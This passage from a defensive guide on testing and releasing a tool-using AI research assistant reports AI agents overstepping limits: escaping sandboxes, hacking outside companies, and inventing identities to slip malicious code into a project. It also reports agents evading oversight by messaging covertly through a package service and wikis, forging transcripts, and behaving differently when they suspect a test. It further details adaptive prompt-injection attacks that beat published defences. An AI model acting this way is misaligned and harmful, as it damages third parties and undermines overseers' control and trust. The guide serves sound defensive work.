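A zero in the last column can also hide near misses. Suppose the harness rejected 41 forms because the reader had written text where a percentage belonged. In those trials the reader followed the hostile page, and only the check on the form stopped the text. If a developer later relaxes that check, some of the 41 could become successful attacks. The log should therefore record every attempt that a control blocks, separately from the harms that occurred.

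### How many trials are enough

No leaks in 300 trials doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If 300 trials produce no failures, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so the developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

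Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The formula for harm along many paths also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An assistant that passed 300 trials could still leak the table to an attacker who publishes a hundred pages.

Comparing two versions takes more trials when the difference is small. About 160 trials per version are usually enough to detect a rise from 2% to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level, developers need about 1,140 trials per version.

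All of this assumes independent trials. If the developers run each of 30 hostile pages ten times, and a given page either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials. Finding no leaks then shows only that the leak rate is below about 9.5%. It's better to write more pages than to repeat the same ones.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show how far real attempts can depart from the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Here are the reported rates for more attempts, next to what independence would predict:

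| Attempts | Reported | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts at the hard ones mostly failed. The formula overestimated the risk here, but it can also underestimate it, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next attempt.

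### Attackers who adapt

Many teams test a defence with a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the defence may pass only because it has learned to recognise those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

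Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed some text, measured how well it worked, and revised the promising versions. The researchers ran this loop with gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrote the best candidates, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to beat it.

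Ten of the defences concerned prompt injection. These results come from different benchmarks, so they show how badly each defence failed but don't rank them:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
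| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

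The remaining two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its maker's rules. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held them to rates as low as 1%. One injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful actions as a routine credential check that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the agent treated the check as part of that request.

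On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback. So a developer who has only run an automated attack can't assume that a person would fail.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and some of the automated attacks could see a detector's confidence score, which an attacker who only controls a web page usually can't. They also tested each defence in isolation. The paper still recommends detectors as a limited layer that blocks unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences try to influence or judge what a model does with text. None is an enforced limit, such as a mail server that refuses outside addresses, so the study gives no reason to abandon such limits.

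Some models have since become much harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues argued that training helps only if it generates new attacks against the model as it learns. OpenAI uses a method of this kind to train its recent models, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. By late 2026, models differed widely. In Gray Swan's public comparison, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switches models to save money could therefore change this risk by a factor of about forty.

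The developers of the research assistant should give a tester the complete design, including the reader's form and the list of permitted sites, and let the tester revise each attack after seeing the result. The fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability.

### Prompt injection results in system cards

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The results depend on the setting, the number of attempts and whether the developer's extra safeguards were on:

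| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% of attacks |
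| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use together | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |

VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 card. The browser figures come from Anthropic, which used an adaptive attacker. They give the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which is lower than the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

The Opus 4.6 results show that a model's resistance to attack in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Most attackers who had 200 attempts at a graphical interface succeeded against the model, but a buyer who saw only the coding result might conclude that it was immune.

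Newer models resist attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 8.5% of 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan succeeded against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to help train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better indication of how the model would fare against an unfamiliar attacker. But Gray Swan's attacks are a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to Astra might succeed more often.

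The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's general test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent, the true browser rate could be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, without Anthropic's production safeguards. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

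None of these results shows the effect of combining web retrieval with code execution. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 had separate headings for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, and VentureBeat lists the same four settings for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's 8.5% is an average across three settings with different agents, not a test of one agent with more tools. A coding agent may well read web pages while being tested, but without matching results for code alone and retrieval alone, nobody can tell what the combination contributed. The research assistant's developers can use the cards to choose a model, but they have to run the four-version comparison themselves.

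### Testing at a larger scale

A small team will run out of ideas for attacks long before it has covered every way an agent can fail. Feng and colleagues automated much of this work with a system called VERA:

1. A language model reads about 800 research papers and sorts what it finds into 124 kinds of risk, 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of environment, such as e-mail or code hosting.
2. VERA combines one entry from each list into a specific harmful goal. After removing duplicates and impossible combinations, it had 39,078 candidates.
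3. For 1,600 of them, it created a complete test with a starting state and a program that checks whether the harm occurred.
4. A second agent plays the attacker for up to ten turns and changes its approach in response to what the tested agent does.

All tool calls pass through a gateway that can add hostile text to a result or replace the result entirely. The gateway records both the original and altered results, so a researcher can later see what the agent received. Each run has its own containers with working e-mail, code hosting, payment, messaging and search services. The research assistant's developers could use a gateway like this to insert attacks into ordinary fetched pages without building a new website for each trial.

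The team tested four agent products. When the attacker controlled only the user's messages, the harmful goal was achieved in 90.6% of runs on average. When the attacker could also alter tool results, the average was 93.9%:

| Agent product | Attacker writes the user's messages | Attacker also alters tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% |
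| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% |

These high rates don't apply directly to the research assistant, because the user is the attacker in both settings, and the company's analysts aren't trying to steal their customers' data. The study didn't test an honest user encountering a hostile web page. It also used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which are older than those in the latest system cards.

The success rate was 70.5% in runs without an attacker and 90.6% with the adaptive attacker. Feng and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of how much the adaptive attacker helps, but their data don't support that conclusion. "Success" means completing a legitimate task in the first case and causing harm in the second, so the difference doesn't measure anything useful. To learn how much adaptation helps, they would have to compare the adaptive attacker with a fixed one on the same harmful goals.

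VERA's scoring can also miss harm that the attacking agent did not detect. If that agent reports failure, VERA records no harm and skips the environment check, which saves time. The research assistant's developers should run their checking script after every trial, whatever either agent reports.

VERA's main contribution is breadth, since it varies the risk, the attack and the environment. It can also replay each case exactly. It doesn't remove one capability at a time, but developers could add this by running all 1,600 cases on all four versions of their agent, which would take 6,400 runs.

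### Difficult tasks without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its assignment because it is trying too hard to finish. Easy tasks rarely reveal this, so testers use very difficult or impossible tasks and watch for unauthorised actions.

OpenAI built such a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The model has to get an answer by breaking into an assigned target, which is extremely hard to do. A nearby system outside the assignment holds the same answer behind weaker protection. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the nearby system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

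Astra had zero failures in OpenAI's test, but not in one by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute put the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it invented identities and made honest contributions to a software project so that its maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

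Milder cases occur in ordinary office work. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution, but GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. After OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

Testers need large samples to find rare failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past programming tasks with Astra, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged 34 runs for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test with 300 tasks would have an 83% chance of finding none. In one flagged run, the user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

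The research assistant's developers can build obstacles into their own tasks:

| Obstacle | What the assistant should do | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| The customer table has no country column | Report that it can't match the customers | Countries that the assistant guessed or invented |
| A customs page requires a login | Report that it can't read the page | Use of a dummy password that the testers left in a file |
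| Two colleagues have the same name | Ask the analyst which one to write to | A message to either of them |
| A needed library is missing | Work without it or stop | Attempts to get around the network block |

They should also run these tasks on all four versions, because an assistant with both web access and Python may get around an obstacle that it couldn't get around with either alone.

### When the model recognises a test

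Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three-day testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The problem seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

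Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

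A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may also behave worse, attacking a target because it thinks nothing there is real. The AI Security Institute couldn't yet tell how far this explained Astra's attacks. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their assignments.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of past tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, far less often than in Apollo's test. When OpenAI excluded runs where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The research assistant's developers could build their test tasks from real analysts' requests,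 replacing the real customers with invented ones.

Passing the test supports only a narrow conclusion, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If the version with controls leaks no data in 300 independent trials, the leak rate is probably below 1% for attacks like those tested, with the same model and settings. The result doesn't cover attackers who adapt more skilfully than the testers did, or harms that the test script doesn't check for.

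Test awareness casts more doubt on a good result than on a bad one. If the version with both tools and no controls seldom leaks data, the model may have behaved safely only because it recognised the test, whereas frequent leaks show a real danger whether or not it did.

The developers can test the controls without relying on the model's behaviour by replacing the model with a short script that makes the most harmful tool calls it can. The script tries to mail the table to a stranger, fetch an address that contains a customer's name, and put program text into the reader's form. The mail server, the fetch tool and the harness should refuse all of these calls. A false percentage in the form will still get through if the script supplies it for both official pages, and the developers should record that as a remaining risk.

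## Deciding on release, watching for failures and repeating the analysis

The research assistant's developers have test results, a list of harms that remain possible, and controls that block most of the harmful calls a script can make. Someone still has to decide whether analysts may use the assistant, and should write down what that decision depends on. Otherwise nobody will notice when a later change makes the decision out of date.

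### The release record

The records from the earlier analysis each cover one scenario. The release record covers the whole agent. It states what the owner has approved, on what evidence, and what would end the approval. For the research assistant it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Approved task | Match an uploaded customer table against published import rules and e-mail a summary to one colleague |
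| Approved combination | Web search, web fetch from listed customs sites, Python without a network, the table, and e-mail inside the company, with the reader and coder kept apart |
| Combinations not approved | Python with network access, and open web fetch in any session that holds the table |
| Evidence for each boundary | Results of the sandbox, network, mail and form tests, each with its date and software version |
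| Remaining harm | A false tariff figure that appears on both official pages, or the table mailed to the wrong colleague |
| Owner | The head of sales analysis, who accepts the remaining harm |
| Stop procedure | The engineer on duty ends all sessions and the administrators cancel the assistant's access, without waiting for the owner |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A customer record reaches an outside address, a boundary test fails, or logging stops for more than an hour |

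The record should include the task because a list of permitted tools doesn't specify what the agent may do with them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the payment limits, so every component would allow the payment. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

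The record should separate evidence that depends on the model from evidence that doesn't. If a script tried to send mail to 20 outside addresses and the mail server refused every attempt, that is evidence that the mail boundary works, whichever model the assistant uses. If 300 trials with hostile pages produced no leaks, that is evidence about the whole assistant, but it no longer applies if the model changes.

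Before release, while nobody depends on the assistant, the owner should set the conditions for withdrawing it. Once the sales team uses it every day, there will be pressure to explain a failure away.

### What the checklists and standards ask for

OpenAI's August 2026 guide ends with seven actions for a company's head of security. The research assistant's developers could answer them like this:

| Action in the checklist | What the developers could show |
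|---|---|
| Know your agents | An entry in the company's list of agents, with the owner, purpose, data and possible actions |
| Prioritise by potential impact | The worst effect the assistant can complete unchecked, which is mailing the table to the wrong colleague |
| Set a gate for expansion | The failure scenarios that someone must write before the assistant gains any new reach |
| Keep authority scoped to the task | Access to one table, for one session |
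| Test safeguards under realistic conditions | Results with hostile pages, and a rehearsal of stopping the assistant |
| Reassess meaningful changes | A list of the changes that reopen the approval |
| Plan for intervention | Logs that show who authorised an action, what the assistant did and what changed |

None of the seven actions mentions combinations, although the body of the guide tells companies to review and test them. A team working only from the last page could complete all seven after reviewing web fetch and Python only separately. The developers should add an eighth line stating that a named person has analysed every combination that could cause harm.

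Official guidance for agents is still being developed. OpenAI refers its readers to the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which run a joint initiative on standards for agents. It also cites a list of ten main risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. CAISI's analysis of agent security summarises opinions submitted in response to a public request for information and sets no requirements. OWASP's list helps teams name risks but doesn't require them to examine web fetch and Python together.

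In its older guidance on "zero trust", NIST tells companies to check requests for access instead of trusting any program inside their own network. This helps with single requests, but each request in a harmful chain may be acceptable on its own. All this guidance is voluntary for most private companies, so a company that wants tool combinations reviewed has to require that review in its own release procedure.

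### Dividing the duties

The company that deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, but it may not control every part of the system. OpenAI distinguishes two arrangements. If the company runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the execution environment, credentials and access controls, while the model provider only supplies the model and processes what the company sends. If the provider runs the agent, the provider does more to secure the service and isolate customers from one another, but the company still decides who may use the agent, which data it can read and which actions need approval.

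The research assistant mixes the two, because its Python sandbox runs on the company's rented machine while web search and fetch run on the provider's servers:

| Part | Duties of the model provider | Duties of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test each version and publish the results | Choose a version and repeat its own tests |
| Web search and fetch | Enforce the limits on addresses and announce changes | Set the permitted sites and the cap, turn off dynamic filtering, and test all three |
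| Python sandbox | None | Isolation, updates and the network block |
| Customer table and e-mail | None | Access, recipients and approvals |
| Logs | Supply records of searches and fetches | Match them with the sandbox and mail logs |
| The combination | General warnings | The whole analysis |

Only the company can do the work in the last row, since the provider doesn't know what the table contains or which colleagues may see it. OpenAI advises the company to find out what evidence the provider can supply for the parts it runs. The company should do this before release, or it may discover only after an incident that nobody recorded the pages the assistant fetched.

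### How boundaries failed in 2026

When two parties divide duties, each can wrongly assume that the other has handled a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic was testing Claude's hacking skills in an environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the network open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly taking them for part of the exercise.

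The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case prompted it to search its old records. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything themselves. Anthropic had to go through 141,006 runs to find the six. Reading 1,000 of them at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. It would have been much easier and more effective for an engineer to try opening a website from inside the environment before the first run.

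Other developers used Irregular and had the same problem. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. OpenAI reported a case in which the fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real website. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), and Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July. Four well-resourced AI companies had therefore relied on a network block that nobody had tested well enough.

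Google didn't disclose its case until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September (Willison, 2026). The company's reason was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real. But Gemini had already entered the systems by then, so the boundary had failed and only the model's own judgement limited the damage. Stopping was still better than carrying on, as one of the Claude models did.

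Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had blocked the sandbox's internet access but had made one exception so that agents could install software from an internal package service, which could itself contact the internet. Agents found flaws in the service and used it to get out of the sandbox. They also used it to leave messages for other agents that were supposed to be working alone.

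OpenAI had tested this sandbox. It concludes in its technical report that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss. Developers of an agent with several tools face the same difficulty, and OpenAI did not overcome it here despite having a large security staff.

OpenAI also had several warnings before the attack, according to the technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

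- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders responsible for security incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, and those on call advised that the run need not stop.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity made the package service fail. OpenAI cancelled their credentials and blocked the routes it knew about, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
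- **8 July:** Agents found another route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 July:** Another alert led to a wider investigation, and by the next day OpenAI had connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but its alert changed nothing. The research assistant's conditions for withdrawal are meant to prevent this. If the rule is that an unexplained connection ends the session, an engineer on call at night doesn't have to judge how serious the connection is.

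Outside investigators confirmed the scale of the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its internal investigation and planned remedies, so readers still have only OpenAI's word on the quality of both.

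The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) left internet access open on purpose, to measure what models could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

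The institute had judged open access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The agents also had no instructions to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed.

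The cases differ widely in how long the failure lasted and in what the organisations changed:

| Case | Boundary | How someone noticed | Time until then | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | A network block that nobody had switched on | A search of old records | About three months | Continuous monitoring of evaluations, and stricter checks on testing firms |
| Google, Meta and Irregular | The same | Irregular told them | About two months for Google | Irregular changed its testing process |
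| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An exception for installing software | An alert about unusual use of credentials | 11 days after agents got out again in July, and 54 after they first did in May | Stronger isolation, monitoring of the models' reasoning, and rules for stopping a run |
| AI Security Institute | None, by choice | An alert about data leaving through an anonymity network | Up to three days, then about an hour to contain it | Detailed network limits, monitoring during runs, and checks that tasks are solvable |

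The institute was fastest because its general security monitoring covered its outbound traffic. It says monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, which it did not have, could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner.

### What carries over to products

Nearly all of these agents were in testing or training, and many ran without the safeguards used in commercial products. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked the surrounding infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but a decrease is plausible. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a sales assistant, for example, would break out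 of its sandbox.

The mistakes people made with the boundaries carry over much better to the research assistant, since none of them depended on the agent being a hacker. The assistant's developers could also assume a network block is still in place after an update has removed it, or allow access to a package server without checking what else the server can do. If the assistant's programs share any service with other agents, the agents may be able to pass messages through it.

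Some of the behaviour also arose during ordinary work. On 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent in training was given a spreadsheet to complete that referred to files on the internet. The agent couldn't open them, so the task was effectively impossible. OpenAI reports that the agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to break into the package service. The research assistant could easily face a similar situation if an analyst gave it a table with a dead link.

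Later reports concern agents using the web. In September, researchers described OpenAI agents that had discovered during a web research exercise that they could edit public wikis. Willison reports that the agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through these edits. Their developers had presumably thought of web access as a way to read. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, along with hundreds of thousands of data queries. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

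The wiki and visa cases give the assistant's developers a reason to recheck the inventory's answer that web fetch changes nothing on other people's sites. That answer is correct only if the tool can't submit a form or edit a page, and if opening a link never triggers an action on any permitted site.

### What to watch

The incidents suggest watching the agent's actions and their destinations more closely than its explanations. OpenAI recommends that companies collect at least the following:

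- the person who started the task, the agent's identity and the task itself
- the context and rules that applied, without unnecessary private content
- each tool action and its destination
- any approval and each decision by a control to allow or refuse
- the result, including what changed

The company should also be able to match these records with its other security logs. For the research assistant, this means giving each session a number that appears in the logs of the web tools, the sandbox and the mail server. Otherwise an investigator who finds a strange e-mail can't tell which page the assistant had read before sending it.

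Refused connection attempts should trigger their own alerts. One may come from a badly written library, but a dozen different ones in a single session look like a search for a way out of the sandbox, even though no data has left. The developers might end a session after three refused connections and have someone read the log before the analyst starts another. They should expect false alarms at first and adjust the threshold, but not raise it just to silence the alerts.

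The logs have to be kept where the agent can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were partly false, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but the research assistant's developers should still rely on the records of the proxy, the mail server and the host machine, which programs in the sandbox can't write to.

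Another model can also read the agent's reasoning and raise an alert. OpenAI had such monitors but didn't run them on the evaluation that led to the attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. A company that rents a model may not receive its full reasoning, which is another reason to base alerts on the agent's actions.

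Someone then has to respond to the alerts. For its most severe ones, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In remarks quoted by Willison, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had also added monitoring so staff can stop a training run immediately if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. OpenAI made that change after a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

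Thirty minutes is quick for a person and slow for a program. Suppose the research assistant's list of permitted sites failed and a hostile page had the assistant send out the customer table in web addresses of 250 characters, one every two seconds. In 30 minutes it could send:

900 × 250 = 225,000 characters

That is about 2,250 rows of the 10,000-row table, at 100 uncompressed characters a row. The cap of ten requests per task would limit the same failure to 2,500 characters, or 25 rows. Monitoring can shorten an incident, but a hard limit bounds how much data the assistant can leak before anyone looks.

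Logging can also expose customer data. A log that stores every program's output will soon contain much of the customer table, and more people may be able to read the log than the table. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions while limiting private content. The developers could record the table's version and the number of rows a program read, without storing the rows themselves.

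### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent, which ends its running work, as a separate operation from revoking its access, which cancels the credentials that let it use other services. It separates them because ending a task may leave those credentials valid, and cancelling them doesn't halt a program that is already running.

The events at OpenAI illustrate why a response needs both. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different model found secret material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. The danger would have been the same even if the earlier runs had ended long before. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

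The research assistant's stop procedure could have these steps:

1. The engineer on duty ends every session and prevents new ones from starting.
2. The administrators cancel the assistant's tokens for the mail server and the tariff database, and its key for the model provider.
3. They check that the old tokens no longer work, since some services accept a token until it expires.
4. They copy the logs and the contents of the sandbox to a place the assistant can't reach, and then destroy the sandbox.
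5. They establish what left the company, what changed and whether another agent uses the same tool.
6. The owner decides whether the assistant may return, and records what the developers have fixed.

OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The developers should time these drills so that they find delays before a real incident. Step 2 might take a day, for example, because the only administrator who can cancel the mail token is on leave. OpenAI would let agents help to reconstruct events, but it limits automatic responses to containment measures that people have approved in advance.

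Any serious incident also needs an investigation into its causes. According to The Decoder, METR's proposals include establishing which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agent took steps to deceive people, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a small company can work through the same questions about a misdirected e-mail in an afternoon.

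### When to repeat the analysis

The approval covers the assistant as it was on the day of release. Several kinds of change should reopen it:

| Change | What it can undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The list of combinations, which grows from 26 to 57 with a sixth capability | The analysis of all 31 combinations that include the new tool |
| A changed connector or tool version | A label such as "can only read" | The inventory entry, with new actions blocked until the owner approves them |
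| A wider list of permitted sites | The claim that web fetch can't send data to an attacker | A check of everything the new site lets a visitor do, and the network tests |
| A new model | All results that depended on the old model's behaviour | The four-version comparison, the obstacle tests and the review of the sandbox |
| More autonomy, such as sending e-mail without approval | The worst effect the assistant can complete unchecked | The remaining harm and the owner's acceptance of it |
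| A new source of data | The label "trusted" | Every record that relied on the label |
| A new host or sandbox version | The isolation settings | The tests from inside the sandbox |

OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It advises companies to keep testing their guarantees automatically. The developers can run the sandbox, network and mail tests every night, since these need no model and take a few minutes. A nightly test would have exposed an open network like the one in Irregular's environment within a day.

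Of the changes that call for repeating the analysis, a new model is the easiest to overlook, because the tools, permissions and network settings may all stay the same. One reason to repeat the tests is that the new model may behave differently. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, though both had the same open internet access. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest of the three Claude models stopped after recognising that its target was real, though Anthropic rightly hesitates to draw conclusions from three isolated cases.

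The other reason is that a stronger model can add rules to the closure calculation. When OpenAI first let its agents install packages, the rule that a package service and Python together give access to the internet may not have been realistic, because no agent could find the flaws this required. Once a model could find them, the rule became true, and the agents could reach more without having been given a new tool.

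The same could happen to the research assistant. An escape from gVisor normally requires exploits for two faults. A hostile web page would have to supply both exploits to a weak model, but with a strong enough model the page might need only to contain an instruction to escape, and the model would work out the exploits itself. The sandbox would still pass all its tests on the day of the model upgrade, because they check only its settings.

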